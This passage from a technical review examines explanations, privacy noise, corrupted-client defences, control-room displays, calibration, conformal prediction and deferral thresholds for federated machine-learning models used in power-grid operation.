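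The order of SHAP attributions can change even without privacy noise, because the software estimates them from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports five runs of the same explanations on several data sets. The top input overall ranked first in 96–97% of the results on two data sets, but in only 70–80% on a third, depending on the set-up. A dispatcher would see the combined effect of sampling and privacy noise, and could easily mistake it for a change on the grid.

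### Adding the noise during training

A federation can also add noise while it trains the model. Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, did this with decision trees, which forecast by asking a series of yes/no questions about the inputs. Normally the training software picks the question that best separates high from low consumption. In their version it picks at random, with chances proportional to

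$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon \cdot \text{gain}}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where the gain measures how well a question separates the cases. If the sensitivity is 1 and two questions have gains of 0.5 and 0.3, the better one is only 0.1% more likely to win at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Oliveira and colleagues used energy data from Belgian homes, split among 20 simulated clients. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the squared error was only 1.18% higher than without privacy protection, but the ranking of the most important inputs changed considerably, and importance spread more evenly across all inputs. In one forecast, outdoor temperature dropped from the main contributors into a group of 13 minor ones. They nevertheless call the overall disturbance minor, because the inputs mostly still affected the forecast in the same way.

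Accuracy probably held up because many of the inputs, such as the temperatures in nine rooms, can substitute for each other. The same could happen in a grid model that uses several nearby weather stations. An explanation would then describe the model correctly and pass a fidelity test, even though the model's choice of inputs was partly due to chance.

### HXAI: explaining a zone's demand from its households

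Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *HXAI*, leave the models alone and add noise to the explanations. Their framework would let a grid company learn which appliances drive demand in a zone without seeing any household's consumption:

1. Each household trains its own forecasting model on its appliance data, inside a secure environment called a Private Data Box.
2. The box uses SHAP to attribute the forecasts to appliances. The household can see the exact results.
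3. When the grid company sends a question, the box checks it against an Information Control Agreement, which sets out the permitted questions, the level of detail, the total budget and an expiry date.
4. If the question would exceed the company's or the household's limit, the box refuses it. Otherwise it adds Laplace noise to the household's totals, releases them and deducts the cost.
5. An aggregator adds up the noisy totals to explain the zone's demand.

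Questions about a whole zone use less of a household's privacy limit than questions about single appliances. If the limit were 6.73 and each question used 0.5, the household's box would answer 13 questions and reject the 14th. The zone's total would then cover fewer households, so a planner comparing January with March could mistake a change in which households are included for a change in demand.

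The limit of 6.73 comes from a simulated negotiation. The household first proposed a budget of 0.16, which left the explanation too noisy to be useful, and then settled on 6.73. Sengupta and colleagues expect households to accept a budget this high only in return for benefits such as better tariffs. The increase reduces the noise by a factor of 42, but it also raises $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 1.2 to more than 800, which is a very weak guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a single time step, so it protects a household's routine over several weeks much less.

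The researchers simulated 50 households with seven appliances each for the negotiation and the questions. They measured the effect of noise separately, on two public data sets of home energy use and one of bike rentals. The table gives the best result for each method at budgets between 0.1 and 20. Cosine similarity is 1 if the noisy attributions have the same relative sizes as the exact ones, and rank correlation is 1 if the two sets are in the same order.

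| Data set | Where the noise goes | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | Each household (HXAI) | 0.9999 | 0.9991 |
| Bike rentals | Each client (HXAI) | 0.9999 | 0.9854 |
| Household power | Each household (HXAI) | 0.9908 | 0.4162 |
| Home appliances | Central total | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Household power | Central total | 0.74 | 0.17 |

These are best cases, so they provide little evidence about strict privacy. Even in these cases, HXAI largely lost the order of the inputs on the household power data. This weakens the researchers' claim that HXAI preserves the order of attributions, which they consider more important than exact sizes. The cosine similarity stayed high on that data, probably because a few large attributions dominate it.

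The exact sizes of attributions also matter if someone has to decide how many megawatts to prepare for. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a test without privacy noise in which sorting numerical inputs into bins shifted SHAP attributions by up to 59 times their normal sampling noise. The top three inputs stayed the same, so anyone checking only the ranking would have missed the shift.

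The poor results for central noise are surprising because adding noise once to a total normally takes less noise than adding it at every household. The two methods may have used differently calibrated noise, so the comparison is weak evidence for HXAI's design.

Sengupta and colleagues intend HXAI for planning, monitoring and diagnosis, such as finding the cause of recurring evening peaks, not for real-time control. They distinguish it from federated learning because the households share explanations but do not train a shared model. Utilities could use the same approach, but they would benefit less from adding up noisy attributions. With 50 similar households, the total is 50 times one household's attribution, while the noise is only about 7 times as large. With three utilities, the total is 3 times as large and the noise about 1.7 times.

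### SHAP as a merging rule at State Grid

Liu and colleagues, most of them at a subsidiary of the Chinese grid company State Grid, developed a load-forecasting framework that uses SHAP during training and never shows the attributions to a dispatcher. Each client adds noise to its update and checks whether the noisy update still reduces the forecast error enough. If it does not, the client raises the privacy budget for that round and tries again. The client also gives more of the budget to the most important neural network layers, so these receive less noise.

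The aggregator then computes SHAP attributions for each client's model on its own test data. It merges the two models with the most similar attributions, weighting them by accuracy, and repeats this until one model is left.

The researchers tested this on load data from 20 power stations from 2004 to 2008, with each station as a client. Forecast errors were close to those of plain federated averaging and clearly lower than those of a standard differentially private method. The gap with the standard method widened as the total privacy budget fell from 30 to 10.

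The merging rule can give an unusual client more influence, whether it is honest or corrupted, unless its model performs badly on the aggregator's test data. Suppose an inland, a city and a coastal utility have equally accurate models, and the inland and city attributions are similar. The aggregator first averages the inland and city models, then averages the result with the coastal model. The coastal model ends up with half the weight and the other two with a quarter each. The framework assumes that all clients have roughly similar data, which would limit this problem, but Liu and colleagues describe their test data as heterogeneous.

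### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the aggregator calculate the clients' average without seeing any single client's update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Take the three utilities that found 10, 20 and 30 MW per degree. Suppose the first and second agree on 70, the first and third on 40, and the second and third on 15:

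- The first sends 10 + 70 + 40 = 120.
- The second sends 20 − 70 + 15 = −35.
- The third sends 30 − 40 − 15 = −25.

The three numbers add up to 60, so the aggregator gets the correct equal-weight average of 20 without learning any utility's own value. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

Secure aggregation hides where a change came from but, unlike noise, does not alter the model or its explanations. If the average rises from 20 to 24 in the next round, one utility may have moved by 12 or all three by 4. An engineer cannot tell from the aggregator's records why forecasts now react more strongly to heat. The protection is also incomplete, because two utilities can pool their values and work out the third's. This is one reason to combine secure aggregation with noise, as xFedAlign does when clients share their explanations.

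### Corrupted clients

A client may send false updates because an attacker controls it, because its owner wants a certain result, or because a meter is faulty. Such updates can distort the model's forecasts. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) demonstrates that they can also degrade the model's explanations while its predictions stay accurate. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports similar manipulation of the scores that measure each client's contribution. A federation that monitors only accuracy would not detect either problem.

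Wasif and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test attribution poisoning, an attack on the explanations. When clients held different mixtures of digits and each explained the model on its own, the attack replaced about 23% of the 128 most important inputs. With xFedAlign, it still replaced about 16%.

Robust aggregation limits the influence of extreme updates. If five clients report 20, 22, 24, 26 and 500 MW per degree, the average is 118.4 but the median is 24. A trimmed mean, which here leaves out the highest and lowest values, is also 24. Krum instead picks the update closest to most of the others.

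An aggregator can also give each client a trust score and give less weight to clients with low scores. According to *Federated Learning for Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, these scores can reflect a client's past reliability, signs of anomalies, or its similarity to the other clients. They don't measure how much a dispatcher trusts the model.

The aggregator can also test each client's contribution on data it holds. Oliveira and colleagues discard trees that fall below a minimum accuracy. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by how well their models perform on trusted data. The method needs only one honest client besides the aggregator and outperformed the median, the trimmed mean and Krum on three image benchmarks. In a grid federation, someone would first have to supply trusted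 data that represent every region.

These defences generally require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Wasif and colleagues specify both secure aggregation and a median, but they say secure aggregation reveals only an average, and a median cannot be calculated from an average. A working system would need more complex cryptography or a party allowed to see each client's update.

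### Why an honest region can look corrupted

If the false value of 500 in the example were instead a correct 5 from a cool coastal region, the trimmed mean of 5, 20, 22, 24 and 26 would be 22, with the coastal value excluded. The software cannot distinguish a corrupt client from one in a mild climate from the number alone.

Load data are non-IID, so differences between updates are normal, as *Initialization Is Critical* (2026) confirms for real smart-meter data. *Federated Learning for Power Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that local generation and market operations can also make a legitimate update look like an outlier. It also criticises current defences for ignoring context, such as whether the grid is in an emergency. The most unusual update may be the most useful one during a coastal storm, for example.

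Trust scores that reward similarity could make this worse over time. A low score reduces the coastal utility's weight, so the shared model fits that utility's data less well. The utility's next update then differs even more from the others, which lowers its score again. Small federations are also vulnerable because most defences assume an honest majority. With three utilities, two corrupted ones can make the third look like the outlier.

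As in the earlier averaging example, a correct explanation would not show the coastal dispatcher the problem, but the utility could find it in its own records. It should have the chance to check those records before the aggregator lowers the utility's score.

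## What the dispatcher sees on the screen

Most of the displays described here show how an action would affect the grid, with little about how a model reached its output. They come from work on non-federated tools, so suggestions about what a screen for a federated model should add are largely inferences.

### GridOptions

GridOptions, TenneT's tool for congestion in part of the Dutch grid, compares strategies. A strategy specifies how each substation connects its lines at every timestep of a day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe three views in the first version:

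- The overview table gives each strategy several rows, with a column for each timestep. The rows contain the highest line loading in normal operation, the highest loading after any single outage, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open busbar couplers (switches that join the two halves of a substation). Yellow and red mark values that exceed a warning threshold.
- The load-flow table gives the details of one strategy. For a chosen hour, the dispatcher can see which lines overload after which outage, and by how much.
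- The substation drawing shows which switches the strategy changes, in the graphical style of the control system that the dispatchers already use.

Dispatchers prefer the default strategy, in which all couplers stay closed, whenever feasible. On one example day, that strategy violated N-1 security for many hours. An alternative that switched two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one timestep.

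In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues recorded three operators using GridOptions and divided the process into 20 steps. The operator picks the day and the data, looks at the default strategy, finds the congested hours and opens the load-flow table to see which elements overload. The operator then adds other strategies to the overview, picks the most promising one and checks it in the load-flow table. The substation drawing comes last, and operators sometimes skipped it because they already knew the switching actions.

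The tool searches for strategies with a fast, approximate power-flow calculation, but the numbers on the screen come from a full simulation in the software TenneT already uses in operation. The first version contains no machine learning, which its developers mention only as a way to speed up the tool later. Since there is no trained model whose inputs an attribution method could rank, the simulated flows serve as the explanation. TenneT has deployed these screens, and all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators, have tried them in a usability test.

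### Evidence for and against several options

GridOptions shows the dispatcher a table of options with evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. This approach is known as evaluative AI. One strategy might remove every overload but require three substation splits, while another needs only one split but leaves a line slightly overloaded at noon. The dispatcher decides whether removing the overload or making fewer splits matters more that day. Viebahn and colleagues expect this design to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, but their evaluation did not compare the table with a single recommendation.

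The options also have to differ enough to be worth comparing. The software groups strategies by the substations they switch, then picks the best strategy in each group for each objective, which leaves about 20 to 30 per day. Renewing even this many daily proved impractical, because dispatchers have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it, and the calculations took too long. In the first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update about once a month after going through new strategies with the operators. The best strategy for an unusual day may not be on that list.

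The table can only contain evidence on criteria that the developers chose. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with TenneT co-authors, uses four: the worst line loading under N-1 security, the number of substation splits, the number of switching actions, and the time spent away from the reference configuration. A dispatcher may reject a plan for some other reason. To find such reasons, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed configurations and asked whether they would switch them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software.

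All the strategies in the table also depend on the same forecast. If the forecast is 60 MW too high, the simulated flows can be wrong for every strategy, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

### RTE's Hypervision

GridOptions is a standalone tool, so it adds another screen to control rooms that already have dozens. Marot and colleagues at RTE proposed a single interface, Hypervision, which organises the work by task. With conventional supervision, dispatchers monitor alarms from many applications and work out for themselves which are related. A Hypervision task would contain the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. Dispatchers could add tasks and reorder them if the automatic ranking was poor.

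An example from the research shows why the time left to act matters. At 7:00, forecasts show a possible overload in one area at 9:00, with three remedies available, and another in a second area at 8:30. Only one action would prevent the 8:30 overload, and the dispatcher has a few minutes to order it. A list sorted by time of overload would correctly put the 8:30 problem first, but it would not show that the dispatcher can wait for a better forecast only on the 9:00 problem.

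The 2020 paper proposes an assistant but does not report a finished one. Parts of the idea now exist as software. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* reports that the French research institute has transferred its InteractiveAI interface to RTE and other organisations. The European research project AI4REALNET built on this interface and, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database, produced a hypervision tool with AI assistance and trust indicators. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026) describes the AINETUS platform, which connects the interface to a grid simulator and several AI agents. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports its public release. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software, lists explanations and uncertainty estimates among its features. A TSO can therefore try such a tool, but its release does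 not show that dispatchers use it in live operation.

### Recommendations in under three seconds

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, built an assistant for real-time work. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error, in a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines, with a reward for reducing line overloads. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), which describes the same assistant, gives an upper bound of $2^{532}$ configurations for this grid, too many to go through by hand.

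The assistant monitors the grid and starts a search when it predicts that a line will exceed its limit. It returns a ranked list of switching actions in under three seconds. The dispatcher can test each one in a power-flow simulation, see whether it preserves N-1 security, and confirm one for execution. The list arrives fast enough to allow these checks even if the dispatcher has only a few minutes. But because the ranking puts one action at the top, it is closer to a single recommendation than the GridOptions table is.

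For the day ahead, the same model can produce several plans that differ in how much they rely on switching or redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues compared them on simulated days with congestion:

| Plan | Remaining overload (% of overload without action) | Switching (% of switching-only plan) | Redispatch (% of redispatch-only plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch only | 0.68 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal preference | 0.39 | 57 | 20 |
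| Switching only | 5.20 | 100 | 0 |

A planner who saw only the equal-preference plan would not know that redispatch alone nearly solves the problem. With all three plans on the screen, the planner can weigh the cost of redispatch against the risk of extra switching. The researchers built an online demonstration of the real-time assistant, but their paper reports no test with operators.

### Checking whether an alert and its explanation cohere

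The display in Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, in *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks*, concerns cyberattacks on small generators and batteries. The users would be security analysts, though a dispatcher might well receive an alarm that they pass on. The system, ExCYDER, labels each alert "verified" or "unverified" depending on whether two descriptions of the model's decision agree. One is the decision path, a series of conditions such as "packet rate above a threshold". The other is a set of SHAP attributions. The score is

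$$\text{consistency} = w_O O + w_D D + w_C C,$$

where $O$ measures how many inputs appear both in the path and among the largest attributions, $D$ measures whether the attributions point in the same direction as the conditions, and $C$ is the share of total attribution that the common inputs account for. The weights $w$ determine how much each part counts. An alert needs a score of at least 50% for the "verified" label.

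In a laboratory test with 121 simulated attack events, the average score was 44.6%, and 54.5% of the alerts passed. Yet the researchers report more than 98% detection accuracy. If that held for the 250 samples in this test, the model misclassified at most five, so at least 50 of the roughly 55 unverified alerts were correct. An analyst who treated "unverified" as "probably false" would dismiss many real attacks.

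The label also cannot confirm that an alert is real, because both descriptions come from the same model and can agree perfectly about a false alarm. A low score may reflect the method more than the alert, since the model combines many decision trees and a single path covers only part of its calculation. The score could still help an engineer find alerts whose explanations need a closer look. Popoola and colleagues built the dashboard and tested it on replayed network traffic, but report no test with users.

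### Which explanation answers which question

| Form of explanation | Dispatcher's question | Example | Status of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution bars | Which inputs moved this forecast or alert? | SHAP attributions of the kind ExCYDER checks | Laboratory system, no user test reported |
| Simulated consequences | What happens to the lines if I order this? | GridOptions load-flow table | Deployed and tested with operators |
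| Alternative actions | What else could I do, and at what cost? | GridOptions overview table | Deployed and tested with operators |
| Similar past cases | When did we last see this, and what worked? | Hypervision | Proposed |
| Text | What do I need to know right now? | Enline's assistant | Product, known from a vendor's account |

A simulated power flow is probably more useful than an attribution for choosing a remedial action. In the N-1 example, two parallel lines each have a limit of 100 MW and carry 60 MW. If a tool proposes redispatch that reduces the total flow by 20 MW, an attribution might show that the proposal depends mostly on the loading of these two lines, which the dispatcher already knew. A power flow shows that each line would carry 50 MW and that if one failed, the other would carry 100 MW, so the action works but leaves no margin. The dispatcher can also repeat the calculation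 in a familiar simulator and later compare it with the measured flows.

However, a simulation's accuracy depends on its inputs. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested their switching plans with wind output 10% higher or lower than forecast, and with 25% more wind in one half of the grid and 25% less in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse. They suggest adding such a test to the assistant so that the dispatcher can see how an action would perform if the forecast is wrong, which neither a single power flow nor an attribution shows.

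Attributions are more useful for questioning the forecast itself. If an attribution assigns 100 MW of a load forecast to heat, a dispatcher who knows that the region has little air conditioning has reason to doubt the forecast. But an attribution takes the input values as given. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a design thesis written with TenneT, describes an operator who compared schedules with measurements and traced an unexpected overload to a plant that had declared 0 MW but was producing 70 MW. An attribution based on the declared schedule would not have revealed the error.

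Similar past cases can include details that a simulation or an attribution lacks, such as a switch's slow response. Marot and colleagues also want the assistant to report how the grid changed after each action, so that dispatchers can learn from the result. In a federation, however, the control room can usually display only its own cases, and the most relevant one may be in another utility's private records.

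Text is quick to read and can combine results from several tools. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a vendor's account, describes an assistant that runs a utility's analysis tools and briefs operators on the results. VDE (2026) reports on Fraunhofer's GridCompanion, another new assistant for control-room staff, which helps with analysis but does not intervene in the grid. A short text may leave out an important outage, so each statement should probably link to the calculation behind it.

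### What a display for a federated model would add

Work on explaining federated energy models gives little guidance on screen design. In *Smart buildings*, Khan, Farooq and colleagues combine federated learning with explanations to manage energy in buildings, and expect the explanations to increase users' trust. The performance gains they claim come from simulations, so their work is among the studies that did not involve operators. The four additions below are proposals that follow from how federated training works.

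The screen should show the model version, because any training round can change the forecast. Suppose the shared model's response to heat rises overnight from 25 to 27 MW per degree. On a day 4 degrees hotter than normal, the forecast increases by 8 MW even if the weather forecast has not changed. The system could run the previous version on the same inputs and display both results, so the dispatcher could tell a change in the model from a change in the weather. Koster's design, a mock-up on which experts gave feedback, has a related menu for comparing the latest congestion forecast with earlier ones, but it does not compare model versions.

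The dispatcher also needs to know whose data shaped the model. For a federation of three utilities, the screen could list each client in the last round and its weight. A dispatcher at the smallest utility in the averaging example would see that the utility's own records count for 10%. The screen should also show whether a defence against corrupted clients excluded the utility's update, as happened to the coastal utility in the trimmed-mean example. With thousands of household meters, the number of meters per region would be more informative than a list of names.

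A dispatcher can most easily judge a disagreement between the shared model and a local one when the screen shows its effect on the grid. In the averaging example, the shared model predicted 100 MW of extra load on a hot day, while the smallest utility's own records implied 40 MW. Suppose all of this extra load flows over two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, that together carry 50 MW on a normal day. With the shared forecast they carry 150 MW, so losing one line would overload the other by 50 MW. With the local forecast they carry 90 MW, so the grid would remain secure if one line were lost. The dispatcher would see that the need for action depends on the choice of model. Koster's mock-up can similarly display several forecast sources side by side, although they are not federated models. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than it looks, since both may use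 the same faulty weather forecast.

How far to trust the local model depends on how closely today's conditions resemble those in the local records. The screen could show how many similar days the control room has on record. If the models disagree on an ordinary day, the shared model may fit the region badly. If they disagree on a day hotter than any in the local records, the local model is extrapolating, and the shared model may have been trained on such days from elsewhere. Other utilities could report how many similar days they have without disclosing the days themselves. Adding or removing one day changes such a count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 2 days would protect any single day with a privacy budget of 0.5 per answer. The model's stated confidence does not measure distance from past cases, and it can be high even in conditions absent from the training data.

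Showing all of this all the time would add to the overload that Hypervision is meant to reduce. A reasonable default would be to show a warning only when the shared and local forecasts lead to different N-1 results, and to keep the version, the client list and the number of similar days one click away.

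## Confidence estimates and when the model should defer

A model can give a confidence estimate with a forecast or a proposed action, and it can defer, or hand the case to the dispatcher, when it is too uncertain. Deferral only helps if the confidence estimates are accurate, because an overconfident model keeps cases that it should hand over. Researchers have tested confidence estimates on real wind and load data with non-federated models. They have tested the federated methods mainly on images and synthetic data, and neither set of tests involved operators.

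### Confidence calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence.

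To check this, an engineer groups past predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A well-calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

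Suppose a control room has logged 1,000 predictions about whether a line would overload:

| Average stated confidence | Predictions | Share that were right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | 65% | 5 |
| 90% | 300 | 85% | 5 |
| 98% | 500 | 90% | 8 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest looking at the largest gap. Here it is 8 points, in the bin that a dispatcher has the least reason to check.

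A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a model useful. If a line overloads in 2% of hours, a model that always predicts "no overload" with 98% confidence has an ECE of zero and misses every overload.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of the time were overconfident, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling often fixed this. It divides the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. In the example, a constant of 1.77 turns 98% into the correct 90%. But it also turns 90% into 78%, although the model was right in 85% of those cases, so no single constant can correct both estimates. *VOLTA* (2026) cites later work in which some newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated, and a 2019 evaluation that found temperature scaling less effective than reported.

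### Conformal prediction

A load forecast in megawatts is almost never exactly right, so its confidence takes the form of an interval. The interval's coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside it. Conformal prediction can build such intervals around any model. Applied to a load forecast, the procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* goes like this:

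1. Set aside $n$ past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute a score for each one, such as the size of the forecast error in megawatts.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For each new forecast, report the range from $\hat{q}$ below it to $\hat{q}$ above it.

With 19 cases and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, $\hat{q}$ is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 45 MW, a forecast of 1,375 MW becomes an interval from 1,330 to 1,420 MW.

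The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than $\hat{q}$. Exchangeable cases must follow the same distribution but need not be independent, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its intervals may be too wide to be useful.

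An interval can change the result of an N-1 check. The two parallel lines from the N-1 example are secure as long as their combined flow stays within 100 MW. A forecast of 90 MW passes, but an interval from 75 to 105 MW shows that the grid may not survive the loss of a line.

Grid data don't fully satisfy exchangeability because each hour resembles the one before, and errors in January differ from those in July. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) identifies this dependence on time and the shifts in distribution as the main difficulty in using conformal prediction for time series. Coverage for wind and load therefore needs to be measured.

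### Tests on wind and load data

Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, tested conformal prediction on six forecasting methods at two British wind farms, with a target coverage of 90%. It brought average coverage close to the target in every case. At one farm, the day-ahead intervals of a method based on decision trees had covered only 83% of outcomes. Conformal prediction raised this to 90% and increased the intervals' average width from 38% to 41% of the farm's capacity.

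Several methods covered too many outcomes in light winds and too few in strong winds. Somers then calibrated separately for light, medium and strong forecast winds. This brought coverage in strong winds to between 87% and 92% and made the intervals slightly narrower on average. Separate calibration did not help when the weather forecast was wrong. In 16% of the periods with strong winds, the forecast had predicted medium winds, and coverage in those periods fell to about 55% with or without calibration.

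Almost all the energy missed in strong winds lay above the interval, because the farms produced more than expected. Where wind farms load the lines, as in the coastal example, the intervals would therefore fail in the hours when an overload is most likely. Somers excluded periods when farm operators had to limit output. These periods are most common in strong winds, so the tests leave out some of the hours that matter most for congestion.

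Another approach adjusts the tolerated miss rate after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the tolerated rate by 4.5 points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.5 points. One miss and nine hits cancel out. Somers found that the best such rule, chosen in hindsight, improved a combined score for width and misses by 3.5% at 30 minutes ahead. A day ahead it made the score 1% worse, probably because the feedback arrives a day late.

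Three other recent papers, none of which uses a federated model, also calibrate by condition or region. *A Grid-Aware Spatio-Temporal Framework for Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2026) calibrates separately for different places and times, and reports coverage close to 90% for load in the Brazilian power system at horizons of 1, 6 and 24 hours. According to *Probabilistic Residual Load Modelling with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2026), separating places and times in this way can reveal local risks that an overall figure hides. *CoCopula* (2026) forecasts renewable output at several sites and gives more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions.

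### One interval for several utilities

In a federation, the errors needed for calibration are spread across the clients. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes the standard solution, in which the clients send compressed summaries of their scores, or use secure aggregation, and the server estimates one $\hat{q}$ for the whole federation. Each client then applies $\hat{q}$ to its own forecasts.

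The method can reach its target overall and still serve one client badly. Suppose three utilities with non-IID data (their loads follow different patterns) share a value of $\hat{q}$ intended to give 90% coverage:

| Utility | Share of cases | Coverage | Misses per 1,000 cases in the federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Middle | 30% | 90% | 30 |
| Largest | 60% | 95% | 30 |
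| All three | 100% | 90% | 100 |

The pooled coverage is 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.6 × 95 = 90%, as stated. But the smallest utility has 10% of the cases and 40% of the misses. Its dispatchers see "90%" on the screen, while the true load falls outside the interval four times as often as they expect. They could find this out by counting the misses in their own log. Over 30 daily peaks, they would expect three and find about twelve.

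The simplest remedy is for the smallest utility to calibrate on its own records, which would widen its intervals until they cover 90% of its cases. This takes less data than training a model. With 100 independent cases, actual coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of the target, and with 1,000 cases it is within about 1 point. Consecutive hours are not independent, so a utility needs more of them for the same accuracy, but the smallest utility in the averaging example has 1,000 records and could probably calibrate without a federated method.

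Pooling helps more with conditions that each utility has rarely seen, such as storms. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) proposes a method that aims for the target coverage in every group of cases, where groups can be clients, conditions or both. Clients sort their scores by group and send a summary for each combination of groups. The server then computes a threshold that depends on which groups a new case belongs to. In a test on photos with five simulated clients, the standard federated method covered 90.2% of cases overall but only 85.6% in one of four overlapping groups. With moderate compression, the new method covered 90.2% to 90.6% in each group.

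Stronger compression weakens the guarantee. At the strongest setting that Wen and colleagues tested, the guaranteed coverage falls by up to 12.5 percentage points, and one group's coverage on medical images was 85.3%. The summaries can also reveal how many cases a client has in each group, so the method offers no formal privacy guarantee and needs a trustworthy server. Someone also has to define the groups in advance, so the method doesn't protect against a kind of bad day that nobody anticipated.

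Rare groups may also have too few cases even after pooling. *FedCF* (2025), which aims to equalise coverage between groups, derives a minimum of $2K/c$ cases for every combination of group and outcome, where $K$ is the number of clients and $c$ the tolerated gap in coverage. Three utilities that tolerate a gap of 5 percentage points would need 120 cases for each combination, and they may not have that many comparable storms on record.

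Other methods tailor the intervals to each client. They differ in which differences between clients they can correct:

- One utility may have overloads more often than the others. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) addresses this case.
- One utility may have hotter days. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) warns that methods which ignore such differences can miss their target severely, and it weights the clients' calibration data to correct for them.
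- The same heat may add 10 MW per degree at one utility and 30 at another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Uncertainty Quantification for Federated Joint Shift*, allow for changes in this relationship as well as in inputs and outcomes.

Giving more weight to the other utilities' days with similar temperatures would not help the smallest utility in the averaging example, because its load responds differently to heat.

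### The deferral rule

A control room still has to decide how confident a model must be before it acts alone. In a decision-support tool, acting alone can also mean that the dispatcher approves a proposal without a detailed check. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is right, $C_r$ the cost of a review and $C_e$ the cost of an error. If a review catches every error, it costs $C_r$ in every case, while acting without one costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. Acting is cheaper when

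$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 50, the threshold is 98%. A calibrated model that defers below this threshold never costs more than 1 per case on average. If the model's confidence is just over 98% but it is right only 90% of the time, as in the reliability table, it would act alone at an average cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5 per case, five times the cost of a review.

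In a federation, this can happen at one utility even if the pooled figures look correct. If the model's accuracy when it states 98% confidence is 90%, 98% and 99.3% at the three utilities above, the pooled accuracy is 98%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, but the smallest utility still loses 5 per case. The threshold should therefore apply to accuracy measured at the utility that uses the model.

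Real reviews are imperfect. Suppose the dispatcher catches a share $d$ of the errors and wrongly replaces a share $w$ of the correct outputs, and that a wrong replacement costs as much as a model error. A review then costs

$$C_r + (1-p)(1-d)\,C_e + p\,w\,C_e,$$

and acting without one is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{d - C_r/C_e}{d + w}.$$

| Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly replaced | Confidence needed to act alone |
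|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98.0% |
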